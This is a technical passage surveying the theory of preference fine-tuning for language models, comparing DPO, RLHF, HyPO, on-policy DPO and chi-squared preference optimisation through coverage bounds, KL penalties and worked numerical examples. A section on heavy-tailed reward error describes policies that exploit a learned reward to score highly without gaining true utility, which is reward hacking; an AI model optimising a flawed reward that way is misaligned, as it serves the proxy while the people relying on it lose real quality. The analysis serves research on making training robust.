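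With global coverage, Song and colleagues bound DPO's suboptimality under the KL-penalised objective by a constant times $C_{\mathrm{glo}}\sqrt\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the mean squared error of the implicit reward on the data. Their proof changes the measure for both responses in a pair at once. Bounding the underrating and overrating separately instead gives $2\sqrt{C_{\mathrm{glo}}\,\varepsilon}$, which is smaller when coverage is poor. Neither bound is informative for long text. At 0.5 nats per token, a typical 500-token response has a reference probability of $e^{-250}$, so $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ exceeds $10^{108}$.

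The counterexample does not apply to RLHF for two reasons. RLHF computes the KL penalty on fresh samples from the current policy, so a policy that often produced C would be penalised. Developers can also clip the reward model's scores, whereas nothing bounds DPO's implicit reward outside the data. If scores lie between $-\tau$ and $\tau$, the exact RLHF solution has a KL divergence of at most $2\tau/\beta$ from the reference policy, and local coverage within that distance is enough for the same kind of bound.

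The local coefficient can still be very large. The formula for the RLHF solution limits its density ratio to at most $e^{2\tau/\beta}$. For $\tau=2$ and $\beta=1$ this limit is about 55, and the bound multiplies the root-mean-square reward error by about 15. For $\beta=0.1$ the ratio can reach $2\times10^{17}$, and the multiplier is about one billion. DPO and RLHF therefore differ in what can go wrong in principle, but the theorem gives no useful guarantee for RLHF with a typical small $\beta$. Song and colleagues conjecture that coverage of the best policy alone would not be enough for RLHF, because a bounded KL divergence allows exponentially large density ratios.

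Shared features can also make up for missing responses in DPO. In a synthetic test with 100 responses and 16 features, Song and colleagues drew all the pairs from 50 responses that did not include the best one. DPO lowered the average log-probability of the preferred responses in the data but raised the log-probability of the unseen best response. In another test, each response had its own free parameter, and DPO raised the average probability of unseen responses even though the data contained no information about their quality.

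### Adding fresh samples to DPO

The counterexample suggests a partial remedy that needs no new labels, because anyone with both models can compute the log-ratio of the trained to the reference policy on any response. Hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO) keeps the DPO loss on the labelled pairs and adds a KL penalty estimated on fresh samples from the current policy. For an idealised version that limits the KL divergence to $2\tau/\beta$, Song and colleagues prove the same kind of guarantee as for RLHF under local coverage.

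They tested HyPO on summaries of Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge and three random seeds:

| Model | Method | Win rate | KL from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

The lower divergence is expected given the added penalty, and the higher win rate suggests that some of DPO's movement away from the reference was harmful. With an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, HyPO had a length-controlled win rate of 30.7% on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval, compared with 28.4% for DPO. On summaries, HyPO's win rates were still lower than those of RLHF with the standard algorithm, PPO. Song and colleagues therefore suggest that coverage may not explain all of RLHF's advantage, and that a separate reward model may also generalise better.

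### How coverage changes from round to round

Coverage can change during training if a developer collects new labels. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) studies DPO in rounds. In each round, the current policy generates pairs of responses, an annotator labels them, and DPO fits a new policy to the labelled pairs, with the original reference policy still in the loss. The analysis assumes policies of the form $\pi_\theta\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{\theta\cdot\phi}$ with $\|\theta\|\le R$, a realisable target $\theta^*$, and Bradley–Terry labels.

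Here the coverage coefficient compares how much the features vary under two policies. Let $C_*(\rho)$ be the largest coefficient between the optimal policy and any policy within distance $\rho$ of $\theta^*$. It equals 1 at $\rho=0$ and never exceeds $e^{2\rho}$. The squared distance from $\theta^*$ after a round is proportional to $C_*(\rho)/n$, where $\rho$ is the distance before the round and $n$ is the number of pairs in it. A better policy therefore generates more informative pairs, which produce a better policy.

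For example, suppose $C_*(\rho)=e^{2\rho}$ and the learner starts at a distance of 3, where the coefficient is about 400. Suppose also that the batch size is such that a round starting at distance $\rho$ ends at a squared distance of $0.002\,C_*(\rho)$. The distance falls to 0.90 after one round, 0.11 after two and 0.05 after three, which is close to the limit that label noise sets for this batch size. Under the same scaling, a learner that samples only from the initial policy would need about 320 batches to reach 0.05.

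Kim and colleagues prove that offline learning needs at least order $C_*(R)/\varepsilon^2$ pairs to reach a distance $\varepsilon$ in the worst case. If $\beta$ is of order $1/R$, on-policy DPO needs order $R^2/\varepsilon^2 + C_*(R)\ln(R/\varepsilon)$ pairs up to logarithmic factors. Poor initial coverage therefore multiplies the $1/\varepsilon^2$ term offline, but only a logarithmic term on-policy. It still increases the number of pairs needed on-policy, because the first batch must be large enough to show which rare responses are good. The KL-penalised objective can also produce faster rates in other ways, but the gain here comes from the on-policy data.

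The theorem describes how the required number of pairs scales, but its constants are too large for developers to use it to decide how many pairs to buy. With ten features, $\beta R=1$, 95% confidence and the distance halved in each of five rounds, the theorem's condition requires more than 20 million times $C_*(R)$ pairs per round, even if we set its unspecified constant to 1. The recursion still suggests using larger batches in the early rounds, when coverage is poor, and in the last round, when precision matters.

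A variant removes the dependence on initial coverage by drawing half of its samples from the current policy and half from a fixed design that spreads comparisons across all feature directions. Two rounds of order $dR^2/\varepsilon^2$ pairs are then enough. But the design requires a separate optimisation over responses for every prompt, which is infeasible over all possible texts.

In summarisation experiments with a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, Kim and colleagues compared five rounds of on-policy DPO with off-policy DPO that made five passes over the first round's pairs. Over five runs, on-policy DPO improved strongly, while off-policy DPO stalled early and got worse after the first pass. For an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model, on-policy DPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 39.8% to 43.2% and then 45.4% over three rounds, while off-policy DPO reached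 41.3% after three passes. These results fit the theory, but in the summarisation comparison the on-policy model also saw five times as many distinct pairs, so the gain does not come from better coverage alone. A reward model supplied all the labels, so the experiments test how quickly the policy learns the reward model's preferences rather than human preferences.

New samples can also do harm if each round uses the latest policy as its reference. REBEL, which fits the policy's log-ratios to differences in a reward model's scores, does this. After $T$ exact rounds its policy is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{T\hat r/\beta}$, as if $\beta$ had shrunk by a factor of $T$, and with enough rounds it collapses onto the highest-scoring response. In the chat experiment, REBEL's length-controlled win rate peaked at 43.8% in the third round and fell to 42.9% by the fifth. Kim and colleagues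 corrected the target by subtracting part of the reward already reflected in the policy, and their version's win rate was still rising in the fifth round, when it reached 44.1%.

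## What the KL penalty toward the reference policy does in a bound

Coverage bounds fail when the trained policy produces responses that the preference data rarely contain. The KL penalty limits how far the policy can shift towards such responses. It also changes how reward error affects suboptimality and which policy is optimal. This KL divergence is between distributions over responses, not over parameters as in PAC-Bayes bounds.

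### A cap on the density ratio

Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1. The optimal policy multiplies each reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and divides by $Z(x)$. The multiplier is at most $e^{1/\beta}$, and $Z(x)$ is at least 1 because it is an average of multipliers that are all at least 1. Therefore

$$\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} \le e^{1/\beta}$$

for every prompt and response. If the learned reward also lies between 0 and 1, the exact RLHF policy obeys the same cap.

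The cap is $e^{1/\beta}$, which is the earlier limit $e^{2\tau/\beta}$ with a score range of 1 instead of $2\tau$. It equals 2.7 at $\beta=1$, 7.4 at $\beta=0.5$ and 22,026 at $\beta=0.1$. Unlike the global coverage coefficient, the cap does not depend on response length.

The cap is still often too large to be useful. If the data come from the reference policy, the average reward error on the fine-tuned policy's responses is at most the root-mean-square error on the data times the square root of the cap, a factor of 148 at $\beta=0.1$. An error of 0.05 on the data then gives a bound of 7.4, which is uninformative because no error can exceed 1. To guarantee an average error of at most 0.1, the error on the data would have to be below 0.0007.

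The actual ratio may be much smaller than $e^{1/\beta}$. A response with a reference probability of 10% cannot become more than ten times as likely, whatever $\beta$ is. Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, therefore state their bounds in terms of the optimal policy's largest density ratio and use $e^{1/\beta}$ only as its upper limit.

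### Why suboptimality becomes quadratic in reward error

Solving the formula for the optimal policy for the reward gives $r=\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\beta\log Z$. Substituting this into the penalised objective of any policy $\pi$ leaves

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb E_x\big[\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)\big].$$

The first term is the same for all policies, and the second is zero when $\pi=\pi^*$. So the suboptimality of any policy under the penalised objective is exactly

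$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi)=\beta\,\mathbb E_x\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

Now let $\hat\pi$ be the optimal policy for a learned reward $\hat r=r+e$. Consider the policies $\pi_t\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{(r+te)/\beta}$, which run from $\pi^*$ at $t=0$ to $\hat\pi$ at $t=1$, and let $Z_t$ be the normalising sum at a given prompt. The first derivative of $\log Z_t$ is the mean of $e/\beta$ under $\pi_t$, and the second derivative is its variance. Integration by parts then gives

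$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)=\frac{\mathbb E_{\hat\pi}[e]}{\beta}-\log\frac{Z_1}{Z_0}=\frac1{\beta^2}\int_0^1 t\,\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_t}(e)\,dt.$$

Since $t$ integrates to one half, some intermediate $t$ satisfies

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)=\frac{1}{2\beta}\,\mathbb E_x\,\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_t}(e).$$

Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024) derive a similar result with a coefficient of $1/\beta$ in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*. Keeping the integral halves the coefficient to $1/(2\beta)$. Adding the same constant to all scores for a prompt does not change the variance, and comparisons cannot identify that constant.

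If the learned reward is never wrong by more than 0.05, the variance is at most 0.0025. The quadratic bound on the suboptimality is then 0.0125 at $\beta=0.1$ and 0.125 at $\beta=0.01$. The linear bound from the previous section, which adds the underrating of the best policy to the overrating of the learned one, gives 0.1 in both cases, so the quadratic bound is much tighter at $\beta=0.1$ but looser at $\beta=0.01$.

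Suppose the reference policy gives A and B equal probability, A's true reward is 0.08 higher than B's, and A's learned reward is 0.02 lower than B's. At $\beta=0.1$, the optimal policy chooses A 69% of the time and the learned policy chooses it 45% of the time, and the suboptimality is 0.0123. At $\beta=0.01$, they choose A 99.97% and 12% of the time, and the suboptimality is 0.067. The suboptimality is smaller at $\beta=0.1$ because the stronger penalty keeps the two policies closer together, and a small move away from the maximum of a smooth function changes its value only to second order.

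The quadratic bound does not remove the coverage problem, because its variance is taken under $\pi_t$, not under the data distribution. At $\beta=0.1$, applying the density-ratio cap to a root-mean-square error of 0.001 on the data gives a quadratic bound of 0.11 and a linear bound of 0.30. With an error of 0.01, the quadratic bound is 11 and the linear bound is 3, so both are vacuous.

### When the faster rate begins

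The mean squared error of a reward model fitted to $n$ observations falls roughly as $\ln N/n$, where $N$ is the covering number, the number of reward functions needed so that every function in the class is close to one of them. Reaching a suboptimality of $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $\ln N/\varepsilon^2$ observations under a linear bound and $\ln N/(\beta\varepsilon)$ under the quadratic bound. For $\beta=0.1$ and $\varepsilon=0.001$, the quadratic bound reduces the factor multiplying $\ln N$ from one million to 10,000.

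Zhao, Ye and colleagues prove that no method can do better in the worst case than the smaller of these two orders, when $\beta<1/4$ and $\varepsilon<1/256$. Their construction has many prompts with two responses each, one of which is better by a small amount $c$. A policy that misses this advantage and chooses each response half the time loses about $c^2/(8\beta)$ in the penalised objective. The learner therefore only needs to detect advantages of order $\sqrt{\beta\varepsilon}$ or more, which takes about $1/(\beta\varepsilon)$ observations per prompt. Without the penalty, the loss is proportional to $c$, so the learner must detect advantages of order $\varepsilon$, which takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ observations. The rate is faster with the penalty because small mistakes reduce the penalised objective less, not because the reward model learns faster.

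The faster rate helps only when the target suboptimality $\varepsilon$ is small compared with $\beta$. The lower-bound proof switches between its two cases at $\varepsilon=\beta/64$, or about 0.0016 for $\beta=0.1$. A developer who would accept a suboptimality of 0.05 gains little.

The matching upper bound requires good coverage, which Zhao, Ye and colleagues obtain by sampling in two stages:

1. The reference policy generates pairs of responses, annotators label them, and the learner fits a reward model and computes an intermediate policy from it.
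2. The intermediate policy generates new pairs, annotators label these too, and the learner fits the final reward model to all the data.

The first stage has to be large enough to bring the reward error below $\beta$ on every response. All the policies $\pi_t$ then stay within a factor of $e^4\approx55$ of the intermediate policy, so the second stage covers them well. Let $C_{\sup}$ be the largest ratio between the squared difference of two reward functions at one response and their mean squared difference under the reference policy, after removing constants that comparisons cannot identify. The two stages need on the order of

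$$\frac{C_{\sup}\,e^{B}\ln N}{\beta^2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{e^{B}\ln N}{\beta\varepsilon}$$

pairs, where $B$ is the largest possible reward. Poor coverage adds to the number of pairs but does not multiply the term that contains $\varepsilon$. The factor $e^B$, which is 2.7 for $B=1$ and 55 for $B=4$, is specific to preferences and comes from the flat ends of the sigmoid, like $1/g$ in the earlier bounds.

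For $\beta=0.1$ and $C_{\sup}=100$, the first stage dominates unless $\varepsilon$ is below 0.001. In the version for direct ratings between 0 and 1, the proof requires at least 1.28 million times $\ln(2N/\delta)$ ratings in the first stage. $C_{\sup}$ can also be much larger than 100. With $d$ linear features, it can be of order $d$ if the reference policy spreads its responses well, but if every response has its own free reward, it is at least of the order of the reciprocal of the smallest reference probability. In simulations with five responses and linear rewards, sampling in two equal stages gave a much smaller suboptimality than sampling the same number of pairs from the reference policy.

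### Fast rates from a fixed dataset

Many developers cannot collect a second round of labels. In *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025) obtain the $1/\varepsilon$ rate from a fixed dataset by using a pessimistic estimate of the reward, so the data need to cover only the optimal policy. But the coverage coefficient multiplies the whole sample size, and their lower bound shows that some such dependence is unavoidable. The main analysis uses observed rewards, and an extension covers pairwise comparisons.

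Ji and colleagues give a nearly complete answer for a simpler problem with $S$ prompts, $A$ possible responses to each, and a separate reward for every combination. Let $C_{\max}$ be the optimal policy's largest density ratio. Up to logarithmic factors, the best possible suboptimality in the worst case is

$$\min\left\{\frac{S A\,C_{\max}}{\beta n},\;\sqrt{\frac{S A\,C_{\max}}{n}}\right\}.$$

The two expressions are equal when both equal $\beta$, so the faster rate begins only when the suboptimality has fallen to about $\beta$. With 100 prompts, ten responses each, $C_{\max}=10$ and $\beta=0.1$, reaching that point takes about one million observations, ignoring constants and logarithms. With ten million observations, the faster rate gives a suboptimality of 0.01, compared with 0.032 at the slower rate.

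Their algorithm subtracts $\sqrt{4\ln(2SA/\delta)/k}$ from the average reward of a response seen $k$ times. In this example, at 95% confidence, a response with 100 observations loses 0.65 and one with 10,000 loses 0.065. The policy then multiplies each response's reference probability by the exponential of its reduced reward divided by $\beta$. According to Ji and colleagues, the best known bound without such a subtraction contains the factor $e^{1/\beta}$.

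The bound depends on the number of responses $A$ because the penalised optimum gives some probability to all of them. If only the reward mattered, finding a single good response would be enough. Suppose the reference policy is uniform and half of the responses have rewards slightly above or below 0.5. Under a strong penalty, each misjudged response adds a small loss to the total.

*Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) proves a $1/\varepsilon$ rate for a penalty on the reversed divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\|\pi)$. But this penalty does not cap the density ratio. Its optimal policy is $\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/(\lambda-r)$, where $\lambda$ makes the probabilities sum to one. For example, let one response have a reference probability of $10^{-9}$ and a reward of 1, and let all others have a reward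 of 0. At $\beta=0.1$, the optimal policy produces that response about 90% of the time, compared with 0.002% under the usual penalty.

### The bias that β introduces

A small suboptimality under the penalised objective does not guarantee a high reward. Let $V(\pi)$ be the expected true reward without the penalty, and let $\pi^\circ$ be any policy we would like to match. Adding the penalties back gives

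$$V(\pi^\circ)-V(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\big[J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\big]+\beta\,\mathbb E_x\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^\circ\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The last term is the bias, and more data cannot reduce it. If $\pi^\circ$ samples only from the best tenth of the reference policy's responses to each prompt, its divergence is $\ln 10\approx2.3$ nats, and the bias is at most 0.23 at $\beta=0.1$. That is about 18 times the 0.0125 from reward error in the earlier example. If $\pi^\circ$ always gives one response to which the reference policy assigns probability $10^{-9}$, the term is 2.07, which makes the bound vacuous for rewards between 0 and 1.

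The actual bias may be smaller. Suppose one response has reward 1 and reference probability 10%, and all others have reward 0. At $\beta=0.1$, the optimal policy's expected reward is then only 0.0004 below the maximum of 1. If the good response instead has a reference probability of $10^{-9}$, the expected reward is close to 0. The optimal policy gives the good response a probability of at least one half only if its reference probability is at least about $1/22{,}000$. The cap that limits the damage from an overrated response therefore also limits the probability of a rare response whose high score is accurate.

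A smaller $\beta$ reduces the bias but increases the effect of reward error. If the error has a standard deviation of at most $s$ under every $\pi_t$, and $\pi^\circ$ has a divergence of $D$ nats from the reference policy, the bound is $s^2/(2\beta)+\beta D$. The best choice, $\beta=s/\sqrt{2D}$, gives $s\sqrt{2D}$, which is again linear in the error. For $s=0.05$ and $D=2.3$, this bound is 0.107. The faster rate therefore disappears when the goal is reward alone. Zhao, Ji and colleagues note that this goal requires at least order $1/\varepsilon^2$ observations.

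The meaning of a bound also depends on which policy the theorem compares the trained policy with. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) defines two gaps, one that includes the KL penalty and one in expected reward alone. Both compare the trained policy with the optimum of the penalised objective, so neither includes the bias that the penalty introduces. A developer who wants to know how far the trained policy falls short of the best achievable reward has to add that bias.

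### A small divergence can hide poor coverage

As the previous section showed, a policy can make a rare response much more likely with only a small increase in KL divergence. Moving 5% of its probability to a response with a reference probability of $10^{-9}$ gives a KL divergence of only about 0.84 nats, but a $\chi^2$ divergence of about $0.05^2/10^{-9}=2.5$ million. The two differ so much because KL multiplies the new probability by the logarithm of the density ratio, while $\chi^2$ multiplies it by the ratio itself. A developer who monitors only the average KL divergence would see nothing unusual about 0.84 nats, even though the data contain almost no information about a response the policy now gives 5% of the time.

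Whether the penalty prevents such a move depends sharply on $\beta$. If the learned reward is 1 for the rare response and 0 for the others, the exact RLHF policy produces the rare response 0.002% of the time at $\beta=0.1$, 33% at $\beta=0.05$ and 99% at $\beta=0.04$.

### χ²-preference optimisation

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, propose to penalise the $\chi^2$ divergence as well. With $\chi^2$ defined as the variance of the density ratio, as before, their objective is

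$$\mathbb E_\pi[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})-\frac{\beta}{2}\,\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

For the optimal policy under the combined $\chi^2$ and KL penalty, the reward equals $\beta\,\phi(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a constant for each prompt, with $\phi(z)=z+\log z$. As in DPO, the constant cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. $\chi$PO therefore minimises the DPO loss with $\phi$ in place of the logarithm, and clips the score difference. The KL term is kept because a pure $\chi^2$ penalty can give some responses zero probability, and the reward formula would not hold for those responses.

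The new term changes the cap on the density ratio from exponential to linear in $1/\beta$. At each prompt, some response has a density ratio of at most 1, so $\phi$ is at most 1 there. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, $\phi$ can differ by at most $1/\beta$ between responses, so no ratio exceeds $1+1/\beta$. This cap is 11 at $\beta=0.1$ and 101 at $\beta=0.01$. The KL cap at $\beta=0.01$ is about $3\times10^{43}$.

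The $\chi^2$ term also grows fast enough to offset reward error. Let $s$ be the root-mean-square error of the learned reward under the reference policy, after subtracting the mean error for each prompt. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the learned reward overrates a policy, relative to the reference policy, by at most $s\sqrt{\chi^2}$. The penalty subtracts $\frac{\beta}{2}\chi^2$, and

$$s\sqrt{\chi^2}-\frac{\beta}{2}\,\chi^2\le\frac{s^2}{2\beta}$$

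for every value of $\chi^2$. The right-hand side has the same form as the quadratic bound above, but it contains the error on the data instead of the error under an intermediate policy. The penalty has thus done the work of pessimism.

Zhao, Ji and colleagues prove a related result for penalties based on strongly convex functions of the density ratio, a class that includes $\chi^2$ but not KL. For these penalties, the $1/\varepsilon$ rate holds without pessimism or any coverage condition. Coverage still matters for reward, because the bias contains $\frac{\beta}{2}\chi^2(\pi^\circ\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, which is large when the data cover $\pi^\circ$ poorly.

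For a class of $M$ policies that contains the optimum of the new objective, Huang and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$V(\pi^\circ)-V(\hat\pi)\;\lesssim\;U e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C\ln(M/\delta)}{n}}+\beta C+\frac{U^2e^{4R}\ln(M/\delta)}{\beta n}$$

for every comparison policy $\pi^\circ$ at once. The coefficient $C=1+\chi^2(\pi^\circ\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ measures how well the data cover $\pi^\circ$, $R$ is the range of the true reward, $U$ limits the differences between implicit rewards, and the symbol $\lesssim$ hides a constant. The best $\beta$ makes the last two terms no larger in order than the first. Unlike the guarantees for DPO, the bound contains no coverage coefficient for the learned policy.

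The guarantee has several limitations. The best $\beta$ depends on $C$, which the developer does not know, and a choice that ignores $C$ gives a bound proportional to $C$ instead of $\sqrt C$. The factor $e^{2R}$ is 7.4 for $R=1$ and about 3,000 for $R=4$. The bound also still contains $\ln M$. If the hidden constant is 1, then with 60,000 pairs, $R=1$, $U=2$, $C=10$ and 95% confidence, the first term is 0.37 for a class of two policies. It exceeds 1, the whole range of the reward, for classes of more than about 40 billion policies, a number that fits in 36 bits. The theorem therefore explains why $\chi$PO should depend less on coverage than DPO, but it gives no useful guarantee for a language model.

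The proof also relies on the Bradley–Terry model. For general preferences, where the aim is a policy that no other policy beats, Huang and colleagues show that coverage of a single policy cannot be enough.

They illustrate the difference from DPO with one prompt and four responses. Response A has a reference probability of one half and a reward of 0.5. Two rare responses, G and H, each have a reference probability of $1/(2n)$, and their true rewards are 1 and 0 respectively. The fourth response has the remaining probability and a reward of 0. The learner knows everything except which of the two rare responses has the reward of 1. For large $n$, about 13.5% of datasets contain neither G nor H, and the learner may then choose the wrong reward function.

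With $n=10{,}000$ and $\beta=0.05$, the DPO policy that corresponds to this wrong reward produces H 69% of the time and A 31%. It loses 0.34 in reward compared with always giving A. The $\chi$PO policy for the same wrong reward loses 0.0004. The DPO policy also lowers the probability of every response in the data, because it moves probability to H, which appears in no pair.

In this example, DPO fails only when $\beta$ is too small. Huang and colleagues prove a constant loss for $\beta$ up to $1/(2\ln n)$, which is 0.054 here. At $\beta=0.11$, the DPO policy loses only 0.01, since the penalty is strong enough to keep H rare but weak enough to let the policy favour A. Huang and colleagues use a more elaborate construction to show that DPO can fail for every $\beta$. They also show that a common remedy, adding a loss that keeps responses from the reference policy likely, does not give the $\chi$PO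 guarantee either, unless the class of policies is convex, which is not the case for large language models.

### Heavy-tailed reward error

Under some conditions, the KL penalty alone is enough. The largest value of the penalised objective is the average of $\beta\log Z$. Putting the reward error $e$ in place of the reward shows that, at each prompt,

$$\mathbb E_\pi[e]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\le\beta\log\mathbb E_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{e/\beta}\big]$$

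for every policy, where the exponent contains the error and the base is the usual constant. If the error has mean zero under the reference policy, the right-hand side also limits how far the RLHF policy's true reward can fall below the reference policy's. For a normally distributed error with standard deviation $s$, it equals $s^2/(2\beta)$, the same value as for the $\chi^2$ penalty. With $s=0.05$ and $\beta=0.1$, RLHF can therefore lower the true reward by at most 0.0125.

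This argument requires the exponential average to be finite, which depends on how quickly large errors become rare. If the probability of an error above $t$ falls as $e^{-t/s}$, the average is finite only when $\beta$ is larger than $s$. If the probability falls as a power of $t$, the average is infinite for every $\beta$.

Suppose an error above $t$ in the learned reward has probability $t^{-3}$ under the reference policy, for $t\ge1$. A policy can then move 0.1% of its probability to responses with errors above one million. This raises the average learned reward by at least about 1,000, with a KL divergence of only 0.034 nats. The other 99.9% of the output is distributed as before, so the true reward may hardly change. A $\chi^2$ penalty would rule out this move, because the $\chi^2$ divergence is about $10^{12}$. Finite error variance is enough for a $\chi^2$ penalty to limit such gains,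 and this error distribution has finite variance.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that when the error in the learned reward is light-tailed, optimal policies reach arbitrarily high true utility as the KL penalty weakens. When the error is heavy-tailed, some policies obtain arbitrarily high learned reward with no more true utility than the reference policy.

Clipping the learned reward prevents unbounded errors, but a bounded error can still be harmful when $\beta$ is small. If the learned reward overrates one response in 10,000 by 1 and is correct on the rest, the right-hand side of the inequality is 0.12 at $\beta=0.1$ and 0.54 at $\beta=0.05$.

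Kwa and colleagues also adapted a discrete optimisation method to measure the tails of existing reward models, and found them consistent with light-tailed error. This suggests the KL penalty may protect against the extreme failure with reward models like these. They warn that future sources of reward could behave differently, since heavy-tailed distributions are common in real applications.

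## Learning a reward model first or the policy directly

RLHF and DPO minimise the same logistic loss on preference pairs, but RLHF searches over the rewards its reward model can express, while DPO searches over the implicit rewards its policy can express. Their bounds differ when one of these sets of rewards is larger, or when only one contains the true reward. The results below assume the Bradley–Terry model, so they don't cover preferences that no reward function can represent.

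### When the two classes match

Suppose the two sets contain the same functions, up to a constant for each prompt. Both methods then fit the same score $\hat s$ to the pairs. DPO's policy is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{\hat s/\beta}$, which is also the policy that maximises the KL-penalised objective when the reward is $\hat s$. RLHF therefore ends with the same policy as DPO.

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy and colleagues, 2025) proved this first, according to *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026). The argument requires that training reach the optimum at every step and that the preference pairs determine the score of every response, but it does not require a realisable reward or unlimited data. If the pairs do not determine every score, the coverage difference between DPO and RLHF reappears.

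### How the bounds depend on dimension, sample size and β

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, study rewards that are linear in $d_R$ features and policies whose log-probabilities are linear in $d_P$ features, apart from the normalising constant. They bound suboptimality in expected reward, without the KL penalty. Leaving out constants and logarithms, their results are:

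| Setting | RLHF | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Realisable reward, exact optimisation | $\beta D+\sqrt{d_R/n}$ | $\beta D+d_P/(\beta n)$ |
| Realisable reward, $t$ gradient steps | adds $(1-1/n)^t+e^{-t}/\beta$ | adds $(1-\beta/n)^t/\beta$ |
| Reward not realisable, exact optimisation | adds $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{app}}$ | adds $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\theta^*}\Vert\pi^*)$ |

The KL penalty gives both methods the same bias, $\beta D$, where $D$ is the KL divergence of the highest-reward policy from the reference policy.

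The term $\sqrt{d_R/n}$ comes from Zhu and colleagues' bound for maximum likelihood. The table omits a coverage factor, one over the square root of the smallest eigenvalue of the data covariance. If the pairs differ so little along one direction that the squared feature difference averages 0.01, the factor is 10.

Label noise leaves a mean squared error of order $d_P/n$ in DPO's implicit reward. This reward is $\beta$ times a log-ratio, so the squared error in the log-probabilities is of order $d_P/(\beta^2n)$, and so is the KL divergence from the optimal policy. Suboptimality under the penalised objective is $\beta$ times that divergence, which gives DPO's term, $d_P/(\beta n)$.

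The quadratic bound of the previous section holds for the exact optimum of any learned reward, so RLHF's statistical term under the penalised objective is also at most of order $d_R/(\beta n)$. In the table, $\beta$ is in the denominator only for DPO because the table uses a linear bound for RLHF and a quadratic one for DPO. RLHF's linear bound remains finite as $\beta$ approaches zero, so RLHF can remove the bias by dropping the penalty, as Nika and colleagues point out. For DPO they recommend $\beta$ of order $\sqrt{d_P/n}$, which gives a statistical term of the same order.

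The second row describes gradient descent on the full dataset, where each step is one pass over the data. With 60,000 pairs, halving RLHF's reward-training term takes about 42,000 steps, and halving DPO's term at $\beta=0.1$ takes about 416,000. Real fine-tuning makes only a few passes, so we can learn little about it from these guarantees.

In the last row, $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{app}}$ is the largest error of the best linear reward, and more data cannot reduce it. For DPO, $\pi_{\theta^*}$ is the best policy in the class and $\pi^*$ the best of all policies, both under the penalised objective. The full theorem uses the smaller of $2\varepsilon_{\mathrm{app}}$ and the term in the table. Nika and colleagues argue that setting $\beta$ to order $1/\sqrt n$ makes the DPO term vanish, provided that the divergence stays bounded. But as $\beta$ falls, $\pi^*$ concentrates on the best responses,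 and the divergence can grow like $1/\beta$. For example, suppose the reference policy is uniform and the best response has features midway between those of two worse ones. No policy in the class can then give the best response more than a third of the probability, and the term approaches the lost reward instead of zero.

### A numerical comparison

Take 60,000 pairs and $\beta=0.1$, and set all constants and coverage factors to 1. The statistical terms for realisable rewards are then:

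| Reward features | Policy features | RLHF | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.041 | 0.017 |
| 4,096 | 4,096 | 0.26 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 4,096 | 0.041 | 0.68 |

DPO's bound is smaller with 100 features each, and RLHF's is smaller in the other two cases. With equal dimensions, DPO's bound is smaller once $n$ exceeds $d/\beta^2$, which is 10,000 pairs for 100 features and about 410,000 for 4,096.

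If the reward and policy use the same features, however, the two methods produce the same policy, so the smaller bound applies to both and the differences in the first two rows disappear. In the third row, using the better bound for each method gives 0.017 for RLHF and 0.26 for DPO, so RLHF still has the smaller bound. The theorem for DPO also requires the policy features to span the reward features. Under these assumptions, the policy class cannot be simpler than the reward class, and the corrected bounds never favour DPO.

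### When one class is too small

With unlimited data and exact optimisation, only the limits of the two classes matter. Shi and colleagues compare the resulting policies by their true KL-penalised objective:

| True reward in the reward class | Best policy in the policy class | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Equal |
| Yes | No | RLHF at least as good |
| No | Yes | DPO at least as good |
| No | No | Equal if the classes match, otherwise either can win |

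An example with three responses, A, B and C, shows how both methods can fail. A and B have a true reward of 1, and C has a true reward of 0. The reference policy is uniform. C's features lie midway between those of A and B, so a linear score must give C the average of their scores.

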